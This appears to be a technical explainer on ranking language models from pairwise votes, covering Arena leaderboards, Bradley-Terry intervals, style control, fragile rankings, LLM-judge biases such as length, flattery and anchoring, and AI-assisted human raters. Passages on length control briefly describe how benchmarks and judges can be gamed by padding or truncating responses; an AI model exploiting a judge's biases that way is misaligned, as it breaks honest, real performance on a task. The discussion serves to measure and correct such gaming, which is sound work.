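The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November was based on 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both scored 1,512.

Carbon leads Neon by 15 points, so it should win about 52 per cent of their comparisons, counting ties as half wins. If 22 of every 100 votes are ties, Carbon should win about 41 and lose about 37. Against Argon, it should win 51 per cent. The model in fifteenth place, 34 points behind Carbon, should still win 45 per cent of their comparisons. These differences may well matter less to a buyer than price or speed.

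On Arena's separate leaderboard for software and IT prompts, Carbon led by one point. Distinguishing a one-point lead from an exact tie would take about 460,000 direct votes.

### Confidence intervals and rank spread

Arena publishes an interval with each score. These were the top four in mid-November, a few days before the scores above:

| Place | Company | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
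| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |

The margins are close to those from $681/\sqrt{n}$, which gives 10.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the second. Chiang and colleagues calculated their margins using "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry formula isn't exactly right.

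The rank spread is the range of places that a model could occupy, given everyone's intervals. Arena calculates it as follows:

- **Best rank:** 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- **Worst rank:** 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

The leader's interval runs from 1,516 to 1,536. Only the second and third models have upper limits above 1,516 (1,527 and 1,517), so the leader could rank as low as third. The fourth model's upper limit is 1,513. The intervals of the two Google models lie entirely above that, so the fourth model's best possible rank is third.

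Arena cautiously treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. The third model scored 1,511 ± 6 points and the seventh 1,502 ± 5, so their intervals overlap. But the scores differ by 9 points, and if the two errors are independent, the margin on that difference is $\sqrt{6^2 + 5^2}$, or about 8 points, so the third model is probably better. Caution still makes sense for a long list, because among tens of thousands of pairs, many gaps of this size will appear by chance.

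### Calculating a ranking with Arena-Rank

Anyone with a table of votes can do these calculations with the free Python package that Arena uses for its own leaderboards, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduces. For a table `df` with columns for the two models and the winner, a basic ranking takes a few lines:

```python
from arena_rank.models.bradley_terry import BradleyTerry
from arena_rank.utils.data_utils import PairDataset

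votes = PairDataset.from_pandas(df)
bt = BradleyTerry(n_competitors=len(votes.competitors))
scores = bt.compute_ratings_and_cis(votes, significance_level=0.05)
```

The last line returns each model's score with its 95 per cent interval. On the release of 140,000 conversations from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points (1,118 to 1,131), and an earlier preview of the same model comes second with 1,098 (1,082 to 1,114). The package also works for sports results and can include extra terms, such as terms for style.

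### Style control

Voters may choose a response because it is long or has neat headings. Style control estimates how much these features are worth and takes them out of the model's score. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it to the site in August 2024. They added four terms to the regression:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = s_i - s_j + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

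Each $z$ is a difference between the two responses, in length, headings, bold text or lists, and each $\gamma$ is the value that voters seem to place on it. The length difference is relative:

$$z_1 = \frac{L_i - L_j}{L_i + L_j}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in a response, where tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process. Responses of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while responses of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

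The regression can separate the effect of length from the effect of the model because no model always writes the longer response. If K beats M more often on prompts where K's response is unusually long, the regression attributes some of K's lead to length. Suppose K wins 60 per cent of the time, a lead of 70 points, and its usual extra length accounts for 40 of those points. K's lead after controlling for length is then 30 points, so it should win about 54 per cent of comparisons between responses of equal length.

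The adjustment noticeably changed the ranking. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first. Length had by far the largest effect.

Style control still matters on the 2026 boards. In mid-November, a Google model with about 125,000 votes had 1,445 points with style control, and an Anthropic model with about 195,000 votes had 1,322, a gap of 123 points. On Arena's board without style control, from late October, they had 1,458 and 1,262, a gap of 196. The Google model should therefore win 76 per cent of ordinary comparisons with the Anthropic model, but only 67 per cent if their responses had the same length and formatting.

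### Is length part of a good answer?

A longer answer may win because it is more useful. Someone who asks how to repair a dripping tap needs every step, and numbered steps are easier to follow than a dense paragraph. If better models give more complete answers, style control attributes some of their quality to length and lowers their scores as a result.

Li and colleagues accept this possibility. Their data are observational, and something they didn't measure could make a response both longer and better. They give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps takes more words and may also improve the answer. They planned randomised trials to separate the effects. Yang and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with their rewritten legal memos.

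Still, the objection doesn't justify using only the unadjusted ranking, because a developer could climb it by training a model to add headings and padding, even if the answers contained nothing new. The unadjusted ranking shows which model's responses voters prefer as they stand, which matters to someone choosing a chatbot, while the adjusted one is more useful to a company that will set the length and format itself. If a model leads only before the adjustment, reading some of its winning responses can help show whether the extra text is useful.

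The value of length also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, and it left style control off the leaderboard for those answers while it studied the effects, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Some evaluations with LLM judges also correct for length.

### Sentiment and other adjustments

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Adding these terms lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style.

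Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. That figure exaggerates the effect of tone, because cheerful responses may also be longer or come from stronger models. In the full regression, very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.03, against 0.24 for length. When LMArena left length and formatting out of the regression, the coefficient for very positive tone rose to 0.04 because it included some of the effect of those features. The number of emoji had almost no effect in either version. Very negative responses beat mildly negative ones 65 per cent of the time, which is hard to explain. LMArena's example of a very negative response is a blunt correction of a nonsensical question, so voters may have been rewarding accuracy.

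The same method can correct for problems in how a site collects votes. In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. Voters in these chats favoured the response on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

### Are two versions of a model harder to tell apart?

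The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of one language model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. If A leads both B and C by 50 points, it should beat each 57 per cent of the time, even if B is an older version of A and C is unrelated.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. They used public information to label related pairs before looking at the votes. They then dropped the ties and added a multiplier $k$ for each kind of relationship:

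$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = k\,(s_i - s_j)$$

For unrelated models, $k$ is 1. A higher value means that votes are more one-sided than the scores predict.

| Relationship | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

The results of the two Llama 3 models against the same other models imply that the larger should win 60.3 per cent of comparisons between them. It won 64.7 per cent of 7,797 direct votes, which corresponds to a rating gap of 105 points instead of the implied 73.

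Thurstone's formula includes a correlation between the impressions that two items make, which may explain this. Two versions of a model will often do well or badly on the same prompts. Those shared ups and downs cancel out when a voter compares the two, leaving the few details where one is better. A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, assuming the correlation between unrelated models is zero. The data also fit another explanation, that some voters like whatever the two versions share and others don't. That would make each version's results against other models less clear-cut without affecting the results between the two.

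About 44 per cent of votes between versions were ties, compared with 35 per cent between unrelated models, so the treatment of ties matters here too. When ties count as half wins, as in the site's own method, the multiplier for versions falls to 1.19. The evidence on versions also comes from only 17 pairs. A newer set of votes pointed the same way but was too small to give precise figures.

Correcting for all this barely changed the ranking. The average model moved by 2 points and none by more than 8, because about 89 per cent of votes were between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one, since the published scores will make the two look too similar. Bakshi and colleagues recommend direct votes between the two versions. In their simulations, about 260 such votes gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points.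 Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many the researchers added.

### How few votes can change first place?

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranked first. Because testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the scores.

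| Votes | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 set questions, expert judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, two votes decided which of two versions of GPT-4 came first. In both, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on Bradley-Terry scores. A loss to an equal opponent leaves a model half a win below what the formula predicted, while a loss to a very weak one leaves it nearly a whole win below. Removing three votes was enough to change the top five.

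These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost certainly change nothing. The result mainly shows that the two scores were almost equal, which a confidence interval would also show. It doesn't show that the wrong model was first. But Huang and colleagues found cases in which a model was alone in first place even after allowing for the intervals, and lost that position when they removed a small share of the votes.

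The researchers think MT-bench's ranking was more robust because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. However, it compared only six models, and the best may simply have had a larger lead. Professional basketball rankings were nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Rankings based on LLM judges' votes were not clearly more or less robust than those based on human votes.

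Suggested ways to make rankings more stable include asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't separate good models from weak ones, and checking votes more carefully. Developers can influence a ranking by choosing which results to publish or by entering several near-copies of a model.

### One ranking for people with opposed tastes

Even with unlimited votes and no bias, a ranking can hide a large minority. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, show this with two imaginary populations that rank six models, A to F:

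| Population | Share of users | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | ABCDEF |
| First | 40% | FEDCBA |
| Second | 10% for each order | ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

For every pair, 60 per cent of each population prefers the option that comes first alphabetically, whether the pair is A and B or A and F. Because the pairwise results are identical, both populations produce the same Bradley-Terry ranking of A, B, C, D, E, F.

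Suppose each user tries the three top-ranked models. In the second population, everyone finds their favourite. In the first, 40 per cent of users find only the three models they like least, and their favourite is ranked last. Everyone in the first population sees a large difference between A and F, because 60 per cent consider F the worst of the six and 40 per cent consider it the best, yet the 60 to 40 result between the two models looks like a modest difference in quality.

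Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for such cases, called local stability. A top $k$ passes if, for every model outside it, no more than $1/k$ of users prefer that model to all $k$ models in it. For a top three, the limit is a third. In the first population, the top three fails because 40 per cent of users prefer F to A, B and C. In the second, it passes because nobody prefers any excluded model to all three.

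They also designed a ranking method that comes close to passing the test for lists of any length. On data partly simulated from real Arena votes, the ordinary ranking could fail the test, while the new method did much better. In the first population, such a method would move F into the top three, although F loses to every other model by 60 to 40. That ranking is useful for choosing a few models to try, but it would mislead anyone who takes third place to mean third best for the average user.

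The method needs several comparisons from each user, because totals for each pair can't distinguish the two populations. Many people, including most participants on Scale AI's Showdown, vote too rarely to provide them. The method also assumes that a user's ranking of models stays the same, but people may want a concise model for one task and a thorough one for another.

Publishing separate rankings for different tasks or groups is simpler, but each ranking is then based on fewer votes. On one small leaderboard in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the top-ranked model had only 179 votes. Its score had a margin of error of plus or minus 47 points, and its possible ranks ranged from 1 to 38.

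## Using a language model as the judge

Researchers can fit a Bradley-Terry model to a language model's verdicts just as they would to human votes. The scores then measure the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

### The judging prompt

An LLM judge receives the user's prompt, two responses and instructions much like those for a human rater. For the message to the neighbour, the text could look like this:

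```text
Below are a user's request and two responses, A and B.
Decide which response would help the user more.
Treat invented facts and ignored instructions as serious faults.
Explain your reasoning briefly, then end with A, B or tie.
```

Request: Write a two-sentence message asking my neighbour ...
Response A: Hi, could you turn the music down after eleven ...
Response B: Please keep your music down after eleven ...
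```

A program then reads the verdict from the last word. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested which verdict formats produced the model ranking closest to Chatbot Arena's. A five-point scale that also recorded how much better the winner was almost always did worse than a plain choice between A and B. Some judges instead return a probability, which distinguishes a clear win from a close one.

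### Running each pair in both orders

Judges can favour a response because of its position, so careful researchers run every pair twice, with the responses swapped. Suppose the judge gives these verdicts on the two messages:

| Run | Response A | Response B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message with the early start | Shorter message | A |
| 2 | Shorter message | Message with the early start | A |

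The judge chose A both times, so it chose a different message each time. In the first run it might praise the friendly tone, and in the second it might praise the message for adding nothing the user hadn't mentioned. Both reasons are sensible, so someone who read only one explanation wouldn't notice the problem. The usual rule is to count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders, and to record a tie otherwise.

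Suppose a judge compares models K and M on 100 prompts. K wins in both orders on 45 of them and M on 30. On the other 25, the verdict flips when the order is swapped, because the judge picks whichever response comes first on 20 and whichever comes second on 5. K would therefore win 65 comparisons if its response always came first and 50 if it always came second. Counting each flip as half a win for each model gives K a win rate of 57.5 per cent. Running each pair once in a random order gives the same figure on average with half as many judgements, but it doesn't show which pairs flip.

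Consistent verdicts can still be biased. A judge that always picks the longer response never flips.

### Checking the judge against people

Before relying on a judge, researchers should test it on pairs that people have already judged, with the same kinds of prompts and models it will be used on. If the judge agrees with people on around 70 per cent of pairs, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 pairs and 4.5 with 400.

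A model judge's rate of agreement with people means little without knowing how often people agree with each other. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare pieces of work the way experts do. It agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71 per cent. The grader is further from matching an expert than these rates suggest, because random verdicts would agree about 50 per cent of the time if the two sides were evenly matched. The grader is 16 points above that level and the experts are 21 points above.

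The gap also grows if we translate agreement into accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a right verdict, each expert finds it with probability $a$, and errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.71$$

This gives $a = 0.82$. A grader that is right with probability $b$ agrees with an expert with probability $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$, and setting this to 0.66 gives $b = 0.75$. A perfect grader would agree with experts 82 per cent of the time, because the experts would be wrong in the other cases. A judge that made fewer mistakes than an expert could therefore agree with experts more often than the 71 per cent of the time that they agree with each other.

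The win rate also depends on which model the judge's errors favour. Suppose people prefer model K's answer in 50 of 100 pairs, and the judge disagrees with them on 20. If ten of the errors favour each model, K's win rate stays at 50 per cent. If all 20 favour K, it rises to 70 per cent. Agreement is 80 per cent in both cases, so researchers should also compare the judge's win rates with those from people.

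### From GDPval's grader to GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA ranks models on the GDPval tasks without human graders. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company, which tests AI models independently, runs version 2.1:

1. Two models do the same task, and the software labels their work A and B at random.
2. The software draws one judge from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini.
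3. The judge receives the task, the reference files and both submissions, with documents supplied as text and as images, and decides which submission is better. A tie counts as half a win for each side.
4. Early matches give each model a wide range of opponents. Later ones mostly pair models with similar scores.

The first version had only one judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* dates the panel to June 2026. Using one judge from the panel per match costs about a third as much as using all three. This doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable, but it keeps one judge's preferences from dominating the scores.

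Artificial Analysis calculates the scores with Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. In its standard form, if $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that submission A is better and $\eta$ is the judge's reliability, then

$$P(\text{judge picks A}) = \eta p + (1-\eta)(1-p)$$

Unreliable verdicts make two models look closer than they are, just as noisy human votes do, and this formula corrects for the effect.

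The methodology doesn't report how often the panel agrees with human experts. The closest recent measurement is in *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), which used a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the same tasks. The judge agreed with experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9 per cent. With so few comparisons, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 55 to 84 per cent, which includes the 66 per cent for OpenAI's grader. *Joules-to-GDP* also counted a win and a tie as the same verdict, whereas the 71 per cent figure for the GDPval experts was calculated with only half credit when one verdict was a win and the other a tie. The three judge models that Zeinali and colleagues compared agreed exactly with each other in 72.3 to 77.2 per cent of cases.

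### DSArena: users and judges on the same reports

*DSArena*, the voting platform for data analysis, provides the most complete recent comparison of users with LLM judges. A user supplies a dataset and a task, two models each produce an analysis, and the user votes without seeing the models' names. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first with 1,858 points and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 1,725. An analysis took 12 minutes on average, and the PDF reports averaged 13 pages.

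In the 1,751 votes with a recorded reason, users cited completeness 60.9 per cent of the time, accuracy 48.5 per cent and better charts 31.8 per cent. The researchers also ran a regression on all the votes that included the models' identities and nine features of the analyses. Users favoured analyses with more figures, more tables and longer running times, but extra words made no clear difference once the regression allowed for the other features.

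The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro judge 500 of the pairs. They agreed with the user's vote in 66.2, 67.2 and 66.6 per cent of cases. The researchers didn't report how often two users would agree on the same pair, so these figures alone can't show whether the judges were poor or the choices were close. But the disagreements followed a pattern:

| Analysis chosen | Users | Average of the judges |
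|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Faster | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

Users favored analyses with more figures and pages more strongly than judges did. Both groups usually preferred the slower analysis, but users were more willing to choose the faster one. Judges had a stronger preference than users for analyses with many tool calls, the steps in which a model runs code or opens a file. The two groups hardly differed in their preferences for word count and number of tables.

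These 500 pairs may be unusual. Across all 2,038 votes, users chose the report with more figures only 57.2 per cent of the time and the one with more pages 50.4 per cent of the time. The table compares users and judges on the same pairs, so the gaps hold for this sample, but they could be smaller on other pairs.

On 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures while the other was more correct. Users picked the more correct report in 40.5 per cent of these cases, and the three judges did so in 67.6 to 78.4 per cent. In a survival analysis, for example, a user chose the report with the stronger charts. Two judges wrote that the other report properly handled cases whose outcome was still unknown and didn't treat a non-significant difference as proof of no difference. This suggests that users overlook statistical errors. However, the judges also determined which report counted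 as more correct, so an independent statistician would need to confirm this finding.

The differences also affected the ranking. The researchers ranked the models by each judge's votes and by users' votes on the same 500 pairs. The rank correlation with the users' ranking was 0.643 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.538 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.455 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of the mismatch is noise. Each model appeared only about 83 times, which gives a margin of error of roughly 75 points, so a second set of user votes wouldn't reproduce the first ranking exactly either. Even so, a company that wants to know which model its analysts will like shouldn't rely on these judges alone.

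### Length, vagueness and flattery

Real responses differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference a judge is reacting to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, for example by praising the user's question, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking general traces of rewriting for the effect of the feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

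GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as the judges and preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges' verdicts differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The researchers' example of a vague response is that exercise "supports health" and improves well-being. The specific version is that exercise reduces fat around the organs, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. A vague claim is harder to prove wrong, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to favour vagueness from training data in which it was rarely penalised.

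Newer judges may have different biases. In the *DSArena* sample, the 2026 judges chose the report with more pages less often than users did. Length bias therefore has to be measured again for each new judge and type of task.

### Earlier scores in the prompt

Human raters followed made-up popularity figures in the experiment by Koo and colleagues, and LLM judges can be swayed in a similar way. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In some runs, the prompt called the text a revision and included a supposed earlier score, which was a random number below 4.

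Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this information. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and the share of texts Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points. The presence of an earlier score seemed to matter more than its exact value. In tests on one model and one task, neither asking the judge to reason step by step nor warning it to disregard the extra information reduced the effect.

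They also tested a classification task from their own company, with human labels as the standard. Showing the judge a wrong earlier label prevented 48 per cent of the corrections it would otherwise have made and turned 10 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones.

The experiments didn't include pairwise comparisons, but a judge that sees its first verdict while judging the swapped pair could be affected in the same way. It is safer to run the two orders in separate conversations and leave out earlier scores, votes and comments.

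### Favouring its own model family

A judge may also prefer its own responses or those of other models from the same company. To reduce this bias, researchers can use a judge from a company whose models aren't being ranked, or several judges from different companies. Artificial Analysis checked for this bias on another benchmark, where judges from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic grade legal work against rubrics. It found "minimal bias" towards the judges' own model families, but still averages the three judges' grades to reduce any bias that remains.

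Even a small bias can matter when models have close scores. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Suppose the Claude judge, which decides about a third of the matches, raised other Claude models' win rates in those matches by 10 percentage points. Their overall win rates would rise by about 3.3 percentage points. For evenly matched models, that is worth around 23 rating points, more than twice Opus 5.5's 9-point lead.

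This ranking shows no evidence of such a bias, and supplying a judge is clearly not enough to rank highly. OpenAI also supplies a judge but had no model in the top fifteen, and Google's best model was fourteenth. The margins of error for the top three models were 25 to 27 points, so their order was uncertain anyway.

### Does comparing make the biases worse?

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, argued that language model judges are more easily fooled when they see two responses together than when they score each one separately. They tested both methods on MT-bench, which has pairs of ordinary responses, and on LLMBar-Adversarial, where one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. Both sets include human verdicts, and the table shows how often each judge matched them.

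| Judge | Deceptive pairs: scored separately | Deceptive pairs: compared | Ordinary pairs: scored separately | Ordinary pairs: compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Separate scoring worked better than comparison on the deceptive pairs but worse on the ordinary ones. On the deceptive pairs, the gap shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be even smaller for current models. Comparison may have worked better on ordinary pairs partly because separate scores often tie even when people prefer one of the responses.

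The researchers also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on the deceptive pairs. In 64 cases, the judge had correctly described the faults of the worse response but chosen it anyway. The researchers then had judges analyse each response on its own before comparing the two. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on these pairs from 36.1 to 54.2 per cent, but GPT-4o's by only 0.3 points.

Gao and colleagues studied rankings of whole models instead of single verdicts. For the same number of calls to the judge, separate scores gave slightly better rankings when the judge was strong, and comparisons gave much better ones when it was weak. This is compatible with the results on deceptive pairs, where weak judges did especially badly at comparing, because most prompts in a ranking produce no deceptive response and random errors on individual prompts tend to cancel out. The rankings became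 much less accurate when the models were of similar quality, which is a problem for developers who want to compare two versions of the same model.

In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues' test on legal work, LLM judges did better with comparisons than with rubrics. The better legal memo was nearly always the longer one, whereas in the deceptive pairs the more attractive response is always the worse one. Comparing may make judges more sensitive to any obvious difference between two responses, which helps only if that difference correlates with quality. JudgmentBench also tested pairwise comparison against detailed rubrics, while Jeong and colleagues tested it against a single overall score.

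*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool that lets people build their own judges, using either direct scoring or pairwise judging. Users describe their criteria in plain language, pick a judge model and check its verdicts on a small sample before applying the criteria to a whole dataset. For pairwise judging, the tool also flags position bias. Participants in a study of 15 data scientists and engineers preferred direct scoring when they wanted clear control over individual judgements, and pairwise judging when the criteria were subjective or subtle.

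Participants refined their criteria between runs, and some also changed their own judgements. Changing a judgement can be reasonable, because the judge's output may help a person notice something they missed. But agreement then rises partly because people have changed their judgements to match the judge's. The final check should use new pairs that people have judged without seeing the judge's verdicts.

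### Correcting for length

Developers can exploit a judge's biases once they know how it will score their model. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark from 2023, used a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Its designers randomised the order of the responses but didn't control for length, because human raters in their data had shown a similar bias towards longer responses. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the benchmark was easy to game. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9 per cent when they told it to be concise and 64.3 per cent when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

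Their solution became the first widely used correction for an LLM judge's length bias. It is a logistic regression with three terms:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{\sigma_L}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term is the difference in general strength between model $m$ and baseline $b$. The second is the effect of length, where $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the response lengths, $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the length difference, and $\phi$ shows how much length affects the verdict. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred. The third term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$, since some models do relatively better on hard instructions. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities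 over all instructions.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9 per cent with concise answers to 51.6 per cent with detailed ones. An older version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models in common, the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena didn't yet control for length, so if the improvement is real, it suggests that the AlpacaEval judge favoured long answers even more than Arena's voters did.

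A developer might truncate a model's responses to instructions on which it did badly. The regression could then attribute the losses to length and remove them from the score. To counter this, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on the length coefficient $\phi$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

Arena's style control followed a few months later. Artificial Analysis now reports length-adjusted scores for HealthBench, a test in which an LLM judge grades replies to health questions against a rubric. *DSArena* includes running time, figures and tables in its regression on user votes.

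This kind of regression works only for features that someone can measure in every response. Software can easily count words, but it can't measure flattery or vagueness as reliably. Another approach is to retrain the judge. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models extra training on pairs in which the flattering, vague or padded version loses. The share of test pairs on which the models disagreed with the human majority fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

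## Giving human raters help from AI

LLM judges and people make different mistakes, so combining them may work better than using either alone. People can judge with help from AI (rater assistance) or judge only the items where the AI's confidence is low (routing). Both can improve accuracy, but some kinds of help lead raters to repeat the AI's mistakes.

### Forms of help

Suppose a user asks which planet has the most moons. Response A names Jupiter, and response B correctly names Saturn. A rater who doesn't know the answer could get help in several forms:

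| Form of help | What the rater might see |
|---|---|
| Search results | Links and short extracts for "planet with most moons" |
| Selected evidence | A quotation from an astronomy site with both planets' totals |
| Critique | "Response A is out of date" |
| Explanation | The AI's reasoning from the evidence to its conclusion |
| Suggested verdict | "B is better", perhaps with a confidence score |

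Raters who are given search results, evidence or the linked claims in DxHF still have to draw their own conclusions. A critique is closer to a verdict, because a rater who reads only criticism of answer A will probably lean towards B.

The main danger is over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance when a person's first answer was right, the AI's advice was wrong and the person switched. Measuring this requires recording the first answer, because otherwise a wrong final answer may be the rater's own mistake. Without first answers, researchers can still compare raters who had AI help with raters who didn't, on the items the AI gets wrong. That shows whether the help makes raters less accurate on those items on average, but not which raters it misled.

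### Early experiments with critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to find faults in summaries. One critique was that a summary of a story's setting should have mentioned that the story took place in a video game. People who saw such critiques reported about 50 per cent more faults than people working alone, and found the planned flaws in deliberately misleading summaries 50 per cent more often. Most of the faults they reported came directly from the model's critiques.

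Two years later, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to criticise code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors hid bugs in code written by ChatGPT to create training examples for CriticGPT. In the test, contractors reviewed code with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, and could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints, so the contractors mainly helped by removing false alarms.

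CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the response with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check, second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24 per cent covers only responses in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted a problem that CriticGPT had invented.

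An AI critic that finds more faults doesn't necessarily help raters choose between two responses. If it finds two more faults in each, their choice may stay the same. If it finds faults more easily in one style of writing, it could push raters towards the response written in the other style.

### Routing uncertain items to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing and assistance together at Google DeepMind. Their raters checked whether single sentences were accurate, rather than comparing responses. The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers served as the correct label.

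The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a search tool. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, dropped badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave this verdict. If the verdict was "accurate" in 24 of 40 valid runs, the confidence was 0.6.

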